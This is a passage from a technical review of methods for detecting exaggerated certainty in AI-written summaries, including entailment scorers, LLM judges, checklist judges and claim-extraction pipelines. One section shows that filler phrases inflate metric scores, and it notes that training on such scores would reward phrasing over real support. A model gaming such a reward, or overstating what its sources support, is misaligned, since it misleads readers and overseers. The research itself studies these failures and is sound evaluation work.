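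| System | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, prompted | 75.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 77.2 |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 77.4 |
| ThinknCheck, 1 billion parameters | 78.1 |
| Jev 1.13.0 | 78.7 |
| Clef | 79.0 |
| Nimble v4 max | 79.5 |
| GauntletScore | 79.5 |

Jev, Clef and Nimble are "decision models", a type of model from 2026 that answers closed questions with probabilities instead of generating text. GauntletScore, a commercial product from Hobbs and Hinson's company, combines the answers of two decision models and a general-purpose model. Its 95% confidence interval is about two points wide, so the order at the top of the table means little.

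Systems with similar averages can also make different kinds of error. One of the decision models inside GauntletScore, used alone, accepts 89% of supported claims but catches only 67% of unsupported ones. The full system accepts 82% and catches 77%. Someone looking for exaggeration would probably prefer the full system, though it still misses almost a quarter of unsupported claims.

Checking one sentence at a time seems to help with long summaries. On a set of news summaries, GauntletScore caught 33 of the 57 that were unsupported, while the decision model alone caught 21. Hobbs and Hinson had AI agents examine 15 summaries that only the full system judged correctly. In eight, the correct judgment depended on isolating one wrong detail in an otherwise correct text, usually something like a wrong quantity or two sides swapped. A dropped hedge is also a small change in a mostly correct text,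 but it doesn't introduce a wrong name or number that a checker could find.

Good results on this benchmark may not carry over to science. *ThinknCheck* also reports a balanced accuracy of 64.7% on SciFact, a set of scientific claims to check against research abstracts. This was 14.7 points better than MiniCheck, whose score was therefore 50%, no better than guessing.

### What makes the scores change

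The obvious way to test whether a scorer detects exaggeration is to delete a hedge, or change "was associated with" to "caused", and measure how far the score falls. No published study appears to have done this for SummaC, AlignScore, MiniCheck or the leading scorers of 2026, though there are several tests of how these scores respond to other edits.

Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested metrics on summaries that people had marked as inconsistent with their source and then corrected with as few changes as possible. A good metric should score the corrected version higher. They also had GPT-4 reword summaries without changing the meaning, which should leave the score about the same.

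SummaC-Conv didn't score the corrected summaries higher than the uncorrected ones. AlignScore and MiniCheck did, but adding an irrelevant sentence from the source to an uncorrected summary often raised their scores as much as fixing the error. MiniCheck's score also tended to fall when a rewrite used a negation to say the same thing. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) found that MiniCheck's scores changed very little under edits that preserve meaning, so its weakness with negation may depend on the type of text. Such stability is useful only if the score changes when the meaning does, and neither study tested changes in certainty.

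Ramprasad and Wallace then tried to fool the metrics. Adding the fragment "the document discusses" to a summary raised the scores of SummaC-Conv, AlignScore and MiniCheck by about 0.10 to 0.15 on average, as much as a real correction did. In one example, which they chose because it was striking, MiniCheck's score for a claim about water rose from 0.005 to 0.49. The exaggerated sentence in the ten-sentence summary above lowered the average by only 0.075. Someone comparing two summaries by their scores could therefore easily mistake a difference in phrasing for a difference in support. Using the scores as a reward in training would encourage models to use phrasing that raises them without improving support.

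One of their filler sentences is close to a hedge: "This summary reflects one possible understanding, though interpretations may differ." Adding qualifiers like this also inflated scores on most of the specialized metrics. A metric sensitive to certainty could reasonably give a more cautious output a higher score, since it is easier to support. But adding a meaningless fragment raised the scores too, so the increase isn't good evidence that the metrics detected the caution.

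The same study gives a reason to expect these metrics to miss dropped hedges. Ramprasad and Wallace trained a simple classifier to predict the human labels from surface features, such as how many words and names the summary shares with the source. All the metrics did worse on the examples that this classifier got wrong. An output that deletes "may" and keeps everything else has nearly perfect overlap with its source, so a metric that relies on surface features will probably score it as supported.

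A prompted language model, GPT-4o-mini, was harder to fool and more sensitive to real corrections, but it tended to use its own knowledge. When the source agreed with well-known facts, it rated an unsupported summary above a supported one only 0.2% of the time. When the source contradicted those facts and the unsupported summary was true, this rose to about 3%. The effect is small, but it could be larger for exaggeration, where the source and the model's knowledge don't conflict outright. For example, if a paper reports only that smoking is associated with a disease and the output says that smoking causes it, a model whose own knowledge includes the causal claim might fail to detect that the paper didn't make it.

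### Certainty errors in real summaries

*TofuEval* (Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a test on natural certainty shifts. Five language models summarized interviews and city council meetings, and professional linguists marked each summary sentence as consistent or inconsistent with the transcript. The researchers then sorted the errors into types, including opinions restated as facts and changes of tense and modality. An example of the latter is a summary that says a judge "has allowed" students to graduate when the source says only that a ruling *could* allow it.

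SummaC and AlignScore caught more errors of every type than GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 did, although GPT-4 usually had the best overall accuracy because it raised fewer false alarms. All the systems were fairly good at spotting invented information, which typically involves names or events that don't appear in the source. The table shows how sentence-level balanced accuracy differed between summaries about main and marginal topics of the conversation.

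| System | Interviews: main / marginal topic | Meetings: main / marginal topic |
|---|---|---|
| SummaC, simpler version | 66% / 74% | 64% / 81% |
| AlignScore | 69% / 76% | 61% / 79% |
| GPT-4 | 65% / 80% | 68% / 90% |

Tang and colleagues suggest that main topics are harder for scorers because summaries about them contain less invented information. If so, scorers do considerably worse on errors that distort what the source said, such as exaggerations.

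Both sets of summaries are now part of LLM-AggreFact, so the benchmark contains some certainty errors. GauntletScore caught 58% of the unsupported sentences about interviews and 73% of those about meetings. Hobbs and Hinson don't break these figures down by error type, and readers can't tell from the benchmark average whether a system caught the modality errors or missed them all.

Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, measured both the certainty of models' claims and whether sources supported them. They had 18 models write short paragraphs about scientific concepts from memory and checked the claims against survey papers and web pages. They found no dedicated metric for overclaiming, so they used Pei and Jurgens' certainty model as a partial substitute.

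In 15,000 paragraphs from six of the models, expressed certainty was not correlated with the share of supported claims. This is weak evidence that the two scores measure different things, because the certainty scores varied so little that a correlation would be hard to detect. Most models averaged between 4.7 and 4.9 on the six-point scale, with a typical spread of less than 0.2 among a model's paragraphs. The paragraphs also had no source text whose certainty they were supposed to match.

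The missing experiment would take little work because the test data already exist. Belem and colleagues have built datasets with deliberate shifts in certainty, and Chen and colleagues have edits that people confirmed make a claim broader or stronger. Running the existing scorers on both would show how far each score falls, and whether it falls further than it does for a harmless rewording.

### Why an entailment model did badly on SPICED

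One published result looks like direct evidence against entailment models. *Modeling Information Change in Science Communication with Semantically Matched Paraphrases* tested how well existing models predict the similarity ratings in SPICED. The entailment model was a version of RoBERTa trained on several standard datasets, and its probability of entailment was used as the prediction.

| Model | Correlation with human ratings |
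|---|---|
| Paraphrase detector | 0.24 |
| Entailment model | 0.36 |
| Similarity model (MPNet) | 0.73 |
| Similarity model (MiniLM) | 0.74 |
| MPNet after training on SPICED | 0.76 |

The entailment model did poorly, but the ratings don't measure how strong a claim is. The instructions told annotators that two findings can be "completely the same" even if they differ in certainty or strength. In the example, one sentence says that eating too much sugar leads to diabetes, and the other says that the two are likely linked. An entailment model that correctly judged that the cautious sentence doesn't support the confident one would give the pair a low score, which would count as a mistake.

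Differences in detail cause a similar problem. Annotators could rate two findings "mostly the same" if one was more general or left out some context. The general version may follow from the detailed one, but not the reverse, so an entailment score, unlike a human similarity rating, depends on which text comes first.

The result is therefore a good reason to use similarity models to find sentences that discuss the same finding. It is little help in comparing how strongly those sentences state it, and a similarity model that fitted the ratings perfectly would sometimes treat an exaggeration and its source as identical.

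### Labels, training data and thresholds

Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their labels treat all errors as equally serious. A summary sentence that changes "could" to "will" gets the same label as one that invents a government policy. Such labels don't train a scorer to measure how much stronger an output is than its source, or even to distinguish strengthening from weakening. If a source says that a drug works and the output says that it may work, the output gets the highest score because it follows from the source.

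Strict systems can also lose points under these labels. GauntletScore did worse than the leading systems on a set of Wikipedia claims, and its errors there were often rejections of fair paraphrases or of claims missing a trivial detail. A developer who wants a higher benchmark score will try to make the system more lenient in such cases. Whether a missing "in some patients" then counts as trivial depends on how the annotators read the sentence, and they were not specifically looking for changes in the strength of a claim.

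Models learn little about certainty from ordinary entailment data. SNLI, a standard training set, takes its source texts from photo captions, which rarely use words like "may" or "suggests". Most unsupported examples change who did what or add something the picture doesn't show. To learn about hedges, a model would need many pairs of sentences that differ only in certainty, with labels for whether each sentence entails the other.

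A scorer needs a threshold to turn its score into a decision. Tang and colleagues used part of their data to choose a separate threshold for each metric, with different thresholds for sentences and whole summaries. Suppose that dropping "may" from an output lowers its score from 0.95 to 0.80 and the threshold is 0.50. A detector given only the final output would still accept it, even though an experimenter with both versions would see the drop.

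A program might detect overclaiming by inserting "may" into each definite claim in an output and scoring both versions against the source. The two scores should be about equal if the source is definite, but the version with "may" should score much higher if the source is hedged. Since irrelevant additions can also raise these scores, the program would need to insert a neutral word or phrase as a control and count only how much more "may" raises the score than the control does.

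## Language models as judges of which text claims more

Certainty classifiers and entailment models learn from labelled examples. A general-purpose language model doesn't need this extra training, because a researcher can simply show it two texts and ask which one sounds more certain. Researchers call a model in this role an *LLM judge*. Belem and colleagues built one to study how models rewrite scientific and medical sentences. It uses gpt-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, and works as follows:

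1. The prompt shows the source and the output as "Text A" and "Text B", without indicating which is the rewrite.
2. Two worked examples show the judge a pair with a clear difference in certainty and a pair with none.
3. The judge reasons step by step about the wording of both texts.
4. It chooses one of five answers: "Clearly A", "Slightly A", "No Clear Difference", "Slightly B" or "Clearly B".
5. A second call repeats the question with the texts in the opposite order.
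6. A program merges the two answers. If they match, it keeps them. If both favor the same text but one says "clearly" and the other "slightly", it keeps "slightly". If they favor different texts, it counts the pair as a tie.

The result is a score from −2 (the source is clearly more certain) to 2 (the output is clearly more certain). Suppose an output drops "may" from the drug X sentence. If the judge rates the output clearly more certain in one call and slightly more certain in the other, the score is 1.

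The published rule doesn't cover pairs where one call finds a difference and the other finds none. Some of Belem and colleagues' example scores are 0.5 or 1.5, which the rule can't produce, so they seem to have averaged the two answers in at least those cases. Their main measure counts any score other than zero as a shift, so a pair with one "slightly" and one "no clear difference" would count as a shift if they averaged the answers, but not if they treated the pair as a tie.

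The judge is asked only about confidence, so if two texts differ only in scope, the correct answer is "No Clear Difference". Belem and colleagues also validated the scale only for pairs that make the same underlying claim, so the claims have to be matched first.

### A test with known answers

To compare ways of measuring certainty, Belem and colleagues needed pairs of texts for which they already knew whether one sounded more certain than the other. They took 400 scientific findings from SPICED that they didn't use in their main experiments, and had GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro edit each finding as little as possible to make it sound less certain, more certain or equally certain. Edits that lowered certainty typically replaced words such as "is" with "may" or "could". Edits that raised it often just added "definitely", "clearly" or "strongly", though some replaced a hedge with a verb like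 "confirms".

Belem and colleagues first tested the existing classifiers. Each one gives a probability that a text is certain and a probability that it is uncertain, and the researchers subtracted the second from the first to get a score between −1 and 1. The shift in score between two texts can therefore range from −2 to 2.

| Classifier | Median shift when certainty was lowered | Median shift when certainty was raised |
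|---|---|---|
| Pei and Jurgens, framing | −0.75 | About 0 |
| Pei and Jurgens, probability | −1.93 | About 0 |
| Wührl and colleagues, retrained | −1.03 | 0.04 |

The classifiers detected decreases in certainty, but their scores barely rose when certainty increased, because most of the original findings already scored near the maximum, as in the earlier example about liver disease. In another pair, changing "demonstrate" to "definitively prove" raised the probability of "certain" only from 0.989 to 0.998.

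These classifiers score each text alone, so swapping the source and the output only changes the sign of the shift. If changing "is" to "may" gives a shift of −1.93, changing "may" to "is" gives +1.93. The classifiers should therefore be fairly good at catching a dropped hedge, which is probably the more harmful error, so Belem and colleagues' conclusion that they can't reliably detect increases in certainty is too broad. The classifiers do miss increases when the source sentence already sounds confident. Pei and Jurgens' model of overall certainty, which the test left out, predicts a rating on a six-point scale and might detect more of these increases.

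Belem and colleagues next had gpt-5.4-nano, a smaller model than the final judge, score each text alone on a scale from 0 to 1. They tested 100 pairs of each kind, and the median shift was about zero. The model often gave both texts the same score when they differed by a single word like "strongly" or "potentially".

Comparing the texts side by side worked much better. The table shows how many pairs out of 100 each version of the judge got right. For the unchanged pairs, the right answer is a tie.

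| Judge | Lowered | Raised | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4-nano | 52 | 69 | 76 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 88 | 80 | 73 |
| gpt-5.4-mini with reasoning | 99 | 91 | 62 |

With reasoning, gpt-5.4-mini never chose the wrong text on the raised and lowered pairs, and its ten errors were all ties or conflicts between the two calls. Since the judge isn't told which text is the source, the score of 99 also suggests that it would catch nearly every dropped hedge of this kind.

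But reasoning also led to more false alarms. Of the 100 unchanged pairs, the judge labeled nine more certain and four less certain, and gave conflicting answers on 25. Belem and colleagues read more than 60 conflicting cases and found that the judge often described the difference as tiny but picked a text anyway, for example between "may serve" and "could function as". The prompt set no minimum size for a difference. Some of these apparent errors may also be real differences, because even the three authors who checked a sample hardly agreed on the unchanged pairs.

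The number of false alarms depends on how conflicts are counted. In this test, conflicts include pairs where only one call found a difference. If all 25 conflicts on unchanged pairs are counted as ties, the judge is right on 87 unchanged pairs instead of 62. Even at these rates, if a model rewrote 100 sentences, raising the certainty of 20 and leaving 80 unchanged, the judge would flag about 18 of the 20 and 7 of the 80. More than a quarter of the flagged outputs would therefore be false alarms.

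The counts come from an earlier version of the prompt, which offered only the answers "Text A", "Text B" and "Tie". Belem and colleagues say that judgments from the final five-point prompt also follow the intended shifts, but they don't give counts for them. The test is easier than real use because its edits change certainty and almost nothing else.

### Comparing the judge with people

Belem and colleagues then compared the five-point judge with human readers on 240 real pairs, in which models had paraphrased a scientific finding or rewritten it as news. They recruited 138 people in the United States with at least an undergraduate degree and kept 129 after quality checks. Each person judged 20 pairs on the same five-point scale, so about 11 people judged each pair.

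The alpha of about 0.25 mentioned earlier comes from this study. Agreement was that low even though people had to pass a screening test by choosing the majority answer on at least four of five practice pairs, which should have removed some of those most likely to disagree.

Belem and colleagues measured how well each person agreed with the rest by calculating Kendall's τ between that person's ratings and the average of everyone else's. The mean was 0.34. The judge's correlation with the human average was 0.47, and its advantage over the best earlier classifier, the retrained one, was 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.25).

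A correlation of 0.47 sounds low, but the human average is itself noisy, so even a perfect judge would score below 1. A standard formula gives the reliability of an average of k people, if α is the reliability of one person:

reliability = kα / (1 + (k − 1)α)

With α = 0.25 and ten people, this is about 0.77. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a judge that perfectly predicted people's average opinion would have a τ of about 0.7. The judge's τ of 0.47 is about what averaging three or four people's ratings would give. These estimates are rough because a five-point scale produces many ties, but they suggest that the judge is clearly better than one annotator and clearly worse than a large panel.

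The average annotator is also easy to beat. The classifier's correlation with the human average must have been about 0.31, slightly below the 0.34 for people. When Belem and colleagues compared it with individual annotators instead, its median correlation was higher than a randomly chosen person's. So a classifier that barely reacts to "definitively prove" looks about as good as a human by this measure.

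One reason is that people's errors are partly random. They get tired or read "may" differently from one item to the next, which lowers their correlation with everyone else. A model's errors tend to be systematic. In Elangovan and colleagues' study of entailment labels, Claude 3 Sonnet gave the same label almost every time (0.93) on pairs where people barely agreed beyond chance (0.04). A model that repeats its answer may therefore be detecting a difference that people don't see, or making the same error each time.

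Rank correlation can't detect an important systematic error. If the judge rated every output slightly more certain than people do, its ranking of the pairs would stay the same, and so would τ, but it would report more inflation and less deflation. The judge isn't told which text is the output, so this could happen only if model-written texts share some feature that it wrongly scores as confidence, such as fluent, active sentences. That seems plausible enough to check, which could be done simply by comparing the share of pairs that people and the judge put in each of the five categories.

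The human study also doesn't follow Elangovan and colleagues' recommendation to separate the pairs on which people agreed from those on which they split. If the judge's 0.47 comes mostly from obvious cases, the judge may be nearly useless on subtle ones. It would be worse if the judge also made mistakes on obvious cases, and at least one of the printed examples looks like such a mistake. A radiology report says that fluid around the heart "would be difficult to exclude", and the paraphrase says that it is "difficult to determine whether or not there is fluid". The judge gave this pair the maximum score for increased certainty, although both sentences leave the question open.

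### Absolute scores or direct comparison

Belem and colleagues attribute the failure of absolute scoring to the lack of a reference point, but their evidence is weaker than it looks because they changed several things at once. The absolute scores came from gpt-5.4-nano with a 20-token limit, which left no room for reasoning, while the best pairwise results came from a larger model that reasoned before answering.

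The fairest comparison of the two methods uses gpt-5.4-nano. With absolute scores, its median shift was about zero, so at most about half of the edits can have moved the score in the right direction. When it compared texts directly, it judged 69 of the raised pairs and 52 of the lowered ones correctly. Direct comparison seems to help with increases, but this test can't show that it helps with decreases. The test also doesn't show how well gpt-5.4-mini would do if it reasoned about each text alone.

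Research on judging the quality of answers also finds that absolute scores lose information. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 rated responses from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and 67% of pairs got identical scores. When the same model compared the responses directly, it nearly always chose one, and its choices recovered much of the lost information. The model could apparently distinguish responses that it had scored the same.

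Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) present the opposing case in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*. They took pairs of responses to ordinary user questions and rewrote the one the judge had liked less to sound more assertive, without changing its content. The judge's preference flipped in 35.5% of cases with direct comparison, averaged over four open models, and in 9% with absolute scores. They also tested pairs that followed a set of formatting instructions equally well. The models gave both responses the same absolute score in 85% to 93% of these pairs, but called only 2% to 7% of them a tie when comparing the responses directly.

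This is weaker evidence against pairwise judging of certainty than against pairwise judging of quality, because a certainty judge is supposed to react to assertiveness, which Tripathi and colleagues treat as a distraction. Their result on ties is more worrying, because it matches the false alarms on unchanged pairs in Belem and colleagues' test. Absolute scoring seems to miss small differences and pairwise comparison tends to detect them, whether or not they matter. The four models Tripathi and colleagues tested are all from 2024, and the prompts explicitly allowed them to declare a tie, so newer models might use that option more sensibly.

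Forced choices can also hide how weak a preference is. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two older OpenAI models judge 29 pairs of similarly good answers, 50 times each. The models' average scores for the two answers differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points on a ten-point scale, but the models still usually picked a winner when comparing the answers.

The five-point scale is a partial remedy. A user who wants few false alarms can count only the "clearly" answers, but will then miss smaller shifts. The choice matters a lot because only about 4% to 16% of the news rewrites in Belem and colleagues' experiments shifted "clearly", a small fraction of those that shifted at all.

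It is also possible to build absolute scores out of comparisons. Belem and colleagues did this to sort their source texts into low, medium and high certainty. They had the judge compare each text with a random selection of others, then with texts of similar rank, and fitted a *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each text a strength s that best explains the results. In a version that allows ties, the probability that text i beats text j is

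P(i beats j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + θsⱼ)

Here θ is at least 1 and controls how common ties are. If two texts are equally strong and θ is 2, each wins a third of the comparisons and the other third are ties. The resulting ranking looks sensible. Plain measurements, such as the number of tweets sent on a particular day, are at the top, and sentences with "may" and "suggest" are at the bottom.

This avoids the ceiling problem the classifiers had, but ranking 397 sentences took up to about 32,000 judgments. It also uses the judge to compare sentences about completely different findings, which the human study did not validate.

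### Order effects

Calling the judge twice, with the order of the texts swapped, shows how often the order changes the answer. For paraphrases of scientific findings, Belem and colleagues' judge picked different texts in its two calls for 7% to 13% of pairs, depending on which model had written the paraphrase. For news rewrites, the range was 10% to 18%. The judge's explanations tended to cover Text B more thoroughly and sometimes mentioned hedges there that they had left out when the same text was Text A. In other cases, the reasoning was nearly the same in both orders but the conclusions were opposite.

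Belem and colleagues tried to resolve these conflicts with a stronger model, GPT-5.1. They gave it both explanations, again once in each order, and had it produce its own verdict. It classified 50% of the conflicts as ties, 11.3% as decreases in certainty and 4.2% as increases. Its two verdicts disagreed on another 33.9%, and Belem and colleagues conclude that these pairs are genuinely ambiguous.

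The paper also reports that the stronger model reduced conflicts from 10% to 6.6% of all paraphrases and from 15% to 9.3% of news rewrites. Those reductions would leave about two thirds of the conflicts unresolved, not one third, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. On either figure, using a stronger model didn't eliminate order effects.

Counting conflicts as ties seems reasonable, but it would make inflation look slightly more dominant than it is. Among the conflicts that GPT-5.1 assigned a direction, decreases outnumbered increases by almost three to one. If 15% of all pairs are in conflict, the rule would hide decreases in about 1.7% of pairs and increases in about 0.6%.

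Swapping the order once can't show whether a verdict changed because of the order or because of ordinary randomness. In Yagubyan's experiment, which shuffled the order between repetitions, an average of 13.6% of verdicts went against the judge's own majority. A majority vote needed 11 repetitions to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict from all 50. Setting the temperature to 0, as Belem and colleagues did, reduced this inconsistency but didn't eliminate it. The answers in Yagubyan's experiment were deliberately close in quality, so most pairs probably need fewer than 11 repetitions, and a few extra calls on the conflicting pairs would be an easy improvement.

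Newer work suggests that order matters less than it used to. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found an average position bias of at most 0.04 in five judge models, compared with 0.10 to 0.76 for style bias. But a judge with a small average bias can still have frequent conflicts. If it favors Text A in half of them and Text B in the other half, its average bias is zero.

Reasoning before answering may also help. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that order and other superficial features affected models' judgments less when reasoning was turned on. In Belem and colleagues' test, reasoning reduced conflicts on the raised and lowered pairs but slightly increased them on the unchanged pairs, from 23 to 25. This may be because a model that has to explain its answer can produce reasons for a difference that isn't there.

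### Judges that penalize hedges

Asking a model which paraphrase is better or more accurate is a risky substitute for using a certainty judge, because many judges give hedged text lower scores even when the hedge is irrelevant to the question.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, gave five models questions with reference answers and had them mark other models' answers as correct or incorrect. Each answer appeared in three versions: plain, with a phrase expressing confidence ("I am confident that"), and with a phrase expressing doubt ("I'm not sure, but"). All three versions should have received the same mark because their content was the same. The table shows the percentage of GPT-4's correct answers that each judge marked as correct.

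| Judge | Plain | Confident | Doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0 | 90.1 | 47.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8 | 94.4 | 91.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6 | 77.9 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5 | 86.5 | 88.5 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 91.2 | 73.7 |

People did much better in a smaller test on 100 answers, where their accuracy was 87.3% for plain and confident answers and 87.0% for doubtful ones. However, some of the phrases are awkward. One answer begins "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", which a strict judge could fairly treat as declining to answer.

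The effect can reverse a comparison between two models. Llama 3 70B preferred GPT-4o's answers to GPT-3.5 Turbo's 58.6% of the time. When Lee and colleagues added expressions of doubt to GPT-4o's answers only, the rate fell to 22.8%. If a judge with the same bias had to choose the better of two paraphrases, it could easily prefer the one that dropped "may".

These results don't show that the same models would be bad at judging certainty, since they clearly respond to hedges. But responding to a hedge isn't the same as measuring certainty. If approval simply rose with expressed certainty, adding "I am confident that" should have made the judges accept an answer more often, yet four of the five accepted plain answers at least as often as confident ones. A general approval score is therefore not a safe stand-in for certainty.

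All five models are old, but the problem remains. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tests judges for 12 biases, including one for assertive wording, and reports that even strong judges such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet are highly susceptible to several of these biases. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) includes a test in which wrong answers begin with phrases like "It is definitively established that" and correct answers begin with "It is possible that".

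The prompt makes a large difference to how much assertive wording sways a judge. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) made one of two candidate answers more assertive and measured the change in the probability that the judge would choose it. The probability moved by at most 2 percentage points with one judging prompt and by 8 to 14 with another. A prompt that works for one judge may not work for another, so anyone who changes the model or the wording should repeat the test on examples with known answers.

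A judge could also treat its own model family's writing differently. Belem and colleagues used gpt-5.4-mini to judge rewrites by several GPT models, including its own, and it found relatively little distortion in them. They repeated the analysis with the retrained classifier, which is based on a much older model, and it ranked the GPT models in the same order. This makes self-preference a less likely explanation for the low distortion, though the classifier also misses some kinds of distortion.

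### Checklists

A checklist judge answers many narrow questions about an output instead of one broad one. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* describes a system that generates its own checklist. A language model reads a description of the task, proposes a few general concepts, such as factual accuracy, and writes several questions for each. For summaries, this produced 30 questions under five concepts. The judge reads the source and the summary and scores each question from 1 to 10. The system then averages the scores within each concept, and a small neural network trained on human-labelled English examples uses the five averages to classify the summary as faithful or unfaithful.

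The six questions on certainty cover most of the ways to lose a hedge. They ask whether the summary:

- presents a tentative claim as definite
- uses words like "proves" or "exactly" that the source doesn't justify
- keeps the difference between "possible", "likely" and "certain"
- leaves out hedges such as "may" or "suggests"
- keeps claims attached to the studies or people who made them
- turns a hypothesis into an established fact

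Other questions cover new causal relationships and missing conditions, which the pairwise certainty judge isn't designed to detect. In principle, a checklist could therefore show how a claim was strengthened.

This checklist doesn't separate the kinds well. About a third of its 30 questions are about certainty, and every concept includes at least one of them, so a single dropped hedge could change all five averages, including the one for factual accuracy. One question asks about "strength, scope, or certainty" together.

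Averaging may cause another problem, because "yes" is a bad sign for only some of the questions. If the judge scored the literal answers, a perfect summary would get 1 on four of the certainty questions and 10 on the other two, for an average of 4. The worst possible summary would average 7, so the range of scores would shrink from nine points to three. The judge may avoid this by scoring how well the summary does on each question, but the wording of the questions is ambiguous.

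The checklist improves overall accuracy. The table compares it with simpler prompting and two earlier checklist systems, with Qwen3-235B as the judge. The figures are balanced accuracy, averaged over the non-English languages.

| Method | Answers based on retrieved passages | News summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 76.7% | 70.1% |
| CheckEval | 77.5% | 71.5% |
| RocketEval | 78.1% | 72.0% |
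| New checklist | 81.6% | 74.9% |

Part of this gain comes from training on human labels. When the language model combined the answers into a verdict without any training, accuracy on the retrieved passages fell to about 77%, hardly better than asking the model directly. On the news summaries, accuracy fell by less than a percentage point.

None of these figures are specific to certainty, because the human labels record only whether a text is faithful. The questions are also leading, since one like "Does the summary omit hedging language?" identifies both the summary and the error to look for. Belem and colleagues' judge is given neither piece of information.

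It should be possible to combine the two approaches by asking separate blind, pairwise questions about certainty, causal force, scope and advice. Accuracy would probably vary a lot between the questions. Belem and colleagues' judge caught at least 91% of deliberate changes in certainty, but the small models that Chen and colleagues tested caught only 30% of the edits that widened the population a claim applied to.

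## Checking long reports and whole papers

Most of the tests so far compare one sentence with another already matched to it. A report by an AI research agent, a language model that searches the web and writes up what it finds, can run to thousands of words and cite dozens of documents. To check such a report, a detector has to pick out the claims worth checking, find the evidence on each, and decide how strong a claim the evidence supports when the documents disagree.

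### Extracting and matching claims

Most systems for checking long texts first split the output into short claims. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, a method in which a language model works through the text sentence by sentence. The model removes anything that can't be verified and uses the context to resolve ambiguous wording, or drops the sentence if the context doesn't settle the meaning. It then splits the rest into claims that make sense on their own.

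In a test on long answers by Microsoft Copilot, 99% of the claims Claimify extracted followed from the text, compared with 89% for the worst of three other methods. Claimify also captured 88% of the verifiable details. VeriScore, another extractor, matched it on the first measure but captured only 56% of the details, so a detector built on VeriScore would leave many claims unchecked.

An extractor can do well on both measures and still change the strength of a claim. If the output contains "drug X reduces fractures" and the extractor turns it into "drug X may reduce fractures", the extracted claim still follows from the output but no longer contains the exaggeration. Claimify also treats recommendations as unverifiable, so it would discard unsupported advice before the check began.

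Splitting also causes trouble with qualifiers. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026), in *TriQua*, give the example of a sentence that puts France's population in 2026 at 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments. If the extractor keeps this as one claim, a wrong year makes the whole claim wrong, but if it splits the sentence, the number can lose the conditions that make it true. Their system stores the core statement with the date and the exclusion attached as separate qualifiers, and gives partial credit when only one of them is wrong.

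Splitting a claim into a core statement and qualifiers doesn't help much when an output drops a qualifier. If the output never mentions overseas departments, there is no qualifier to mark as wrong, and the checker catches the error only if it rejects the core statement. Short claims may be better checked whole. In the main comparison, checking each claim whole gave an F1 of 86.2% with the larger of two models, against 85.9% for *TriQua*. With the smaller model, the scores were 87.6% and 83.5%.

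Extraction prompts can include explicit instructions to keep hedges. The prompt in *CREDENCE* (2026) requires the model to keep the source's modality and reporting verb, and never to present a reported intention as a fact. But it also requires the model to split "A because B" into "A" and "B", which deletes the causal claim.

Extraction errors seem to be fairly rare. A hand check in *VetScore* (2026), a system for veterinary questions, found problems in 11 of 120 text segments, and correcting them changed the average score by only 0.006. An extractor can also silently "correct" a claim using information from its training, but *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) reports this in only 0.2% to 0.5% of claims when the prompt doesn't invite corrections. However, five of the 11 problems in the veterinary check were slight changes in meaning, which may hardly matter for deciding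 whether a claim is true but are often what an exaggeration detector has to find.

Once the detector has a list of claims, it needs the right evidence for each. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports that splitting a claim improves fact-checking when each part has its own evidence, but can make no difference or do harm when the evidence is coarse or the labels are noisy. Even a well-matched passage may support a claim when read alone but not once the reader knows the missing conditions. This is a common way for a long report to overstate its sources. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) labels such passages "undercutters", but its system doesn't solve the problem.

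### How SmoothScore works

Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, built a detector for this setting. By "smoothing" they mean drawing a conclusion that has some support but is stronger or broader than the cited documents justify as a whole. Their pipeline, SmoothScore, has five steps:

1. A language model extracts the report's main conclusions, usually four to eight. It copies each one whole, in the report's own words, including hedges, conditions and any "however" that follows.
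2. For each conclusion, the model searches every cited document twice. One search collects quotations that support the conclusion. The other, skeptical search collects quotations that contradict it, limit it or show an alternative doing well.
3. The model lists the aspects of the conclusion that each document discusses, such as accuracy or cost, and merges the lists.
4. It files each quotation under the aspect it concerns, whichever side it supports.
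5. A stronger model reads the conclusion with the sorted evidence and scores it from 1 to 5.

GPT-5-mini carries out the first four steps and GPT-5 acts as the judge. Copying conclusions whole should avoid most of the extraction problems above, and sorting by aspect puts comparable findings side by side. The score reflects the smallest change that would make the conclusion faithful to the evidence:

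| Score | Change needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Add a caveat |
| 3 | Change something important, such as the scope or the certainty |
| 4 | Narrow or rebalance the whole conclusion |
| 5 | Replace the conclusion |

One report concluded that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains a model on answers that can be checked automatically, will become "a mainstream component" of training for reasoning models. The searches found 61 quotations for this conclusion and 77 against it, but the judge gave it a 2. Most objections were about the method's limits or the success of alternatives, and a method can be a mainstream component without being the only one or working everywhere.

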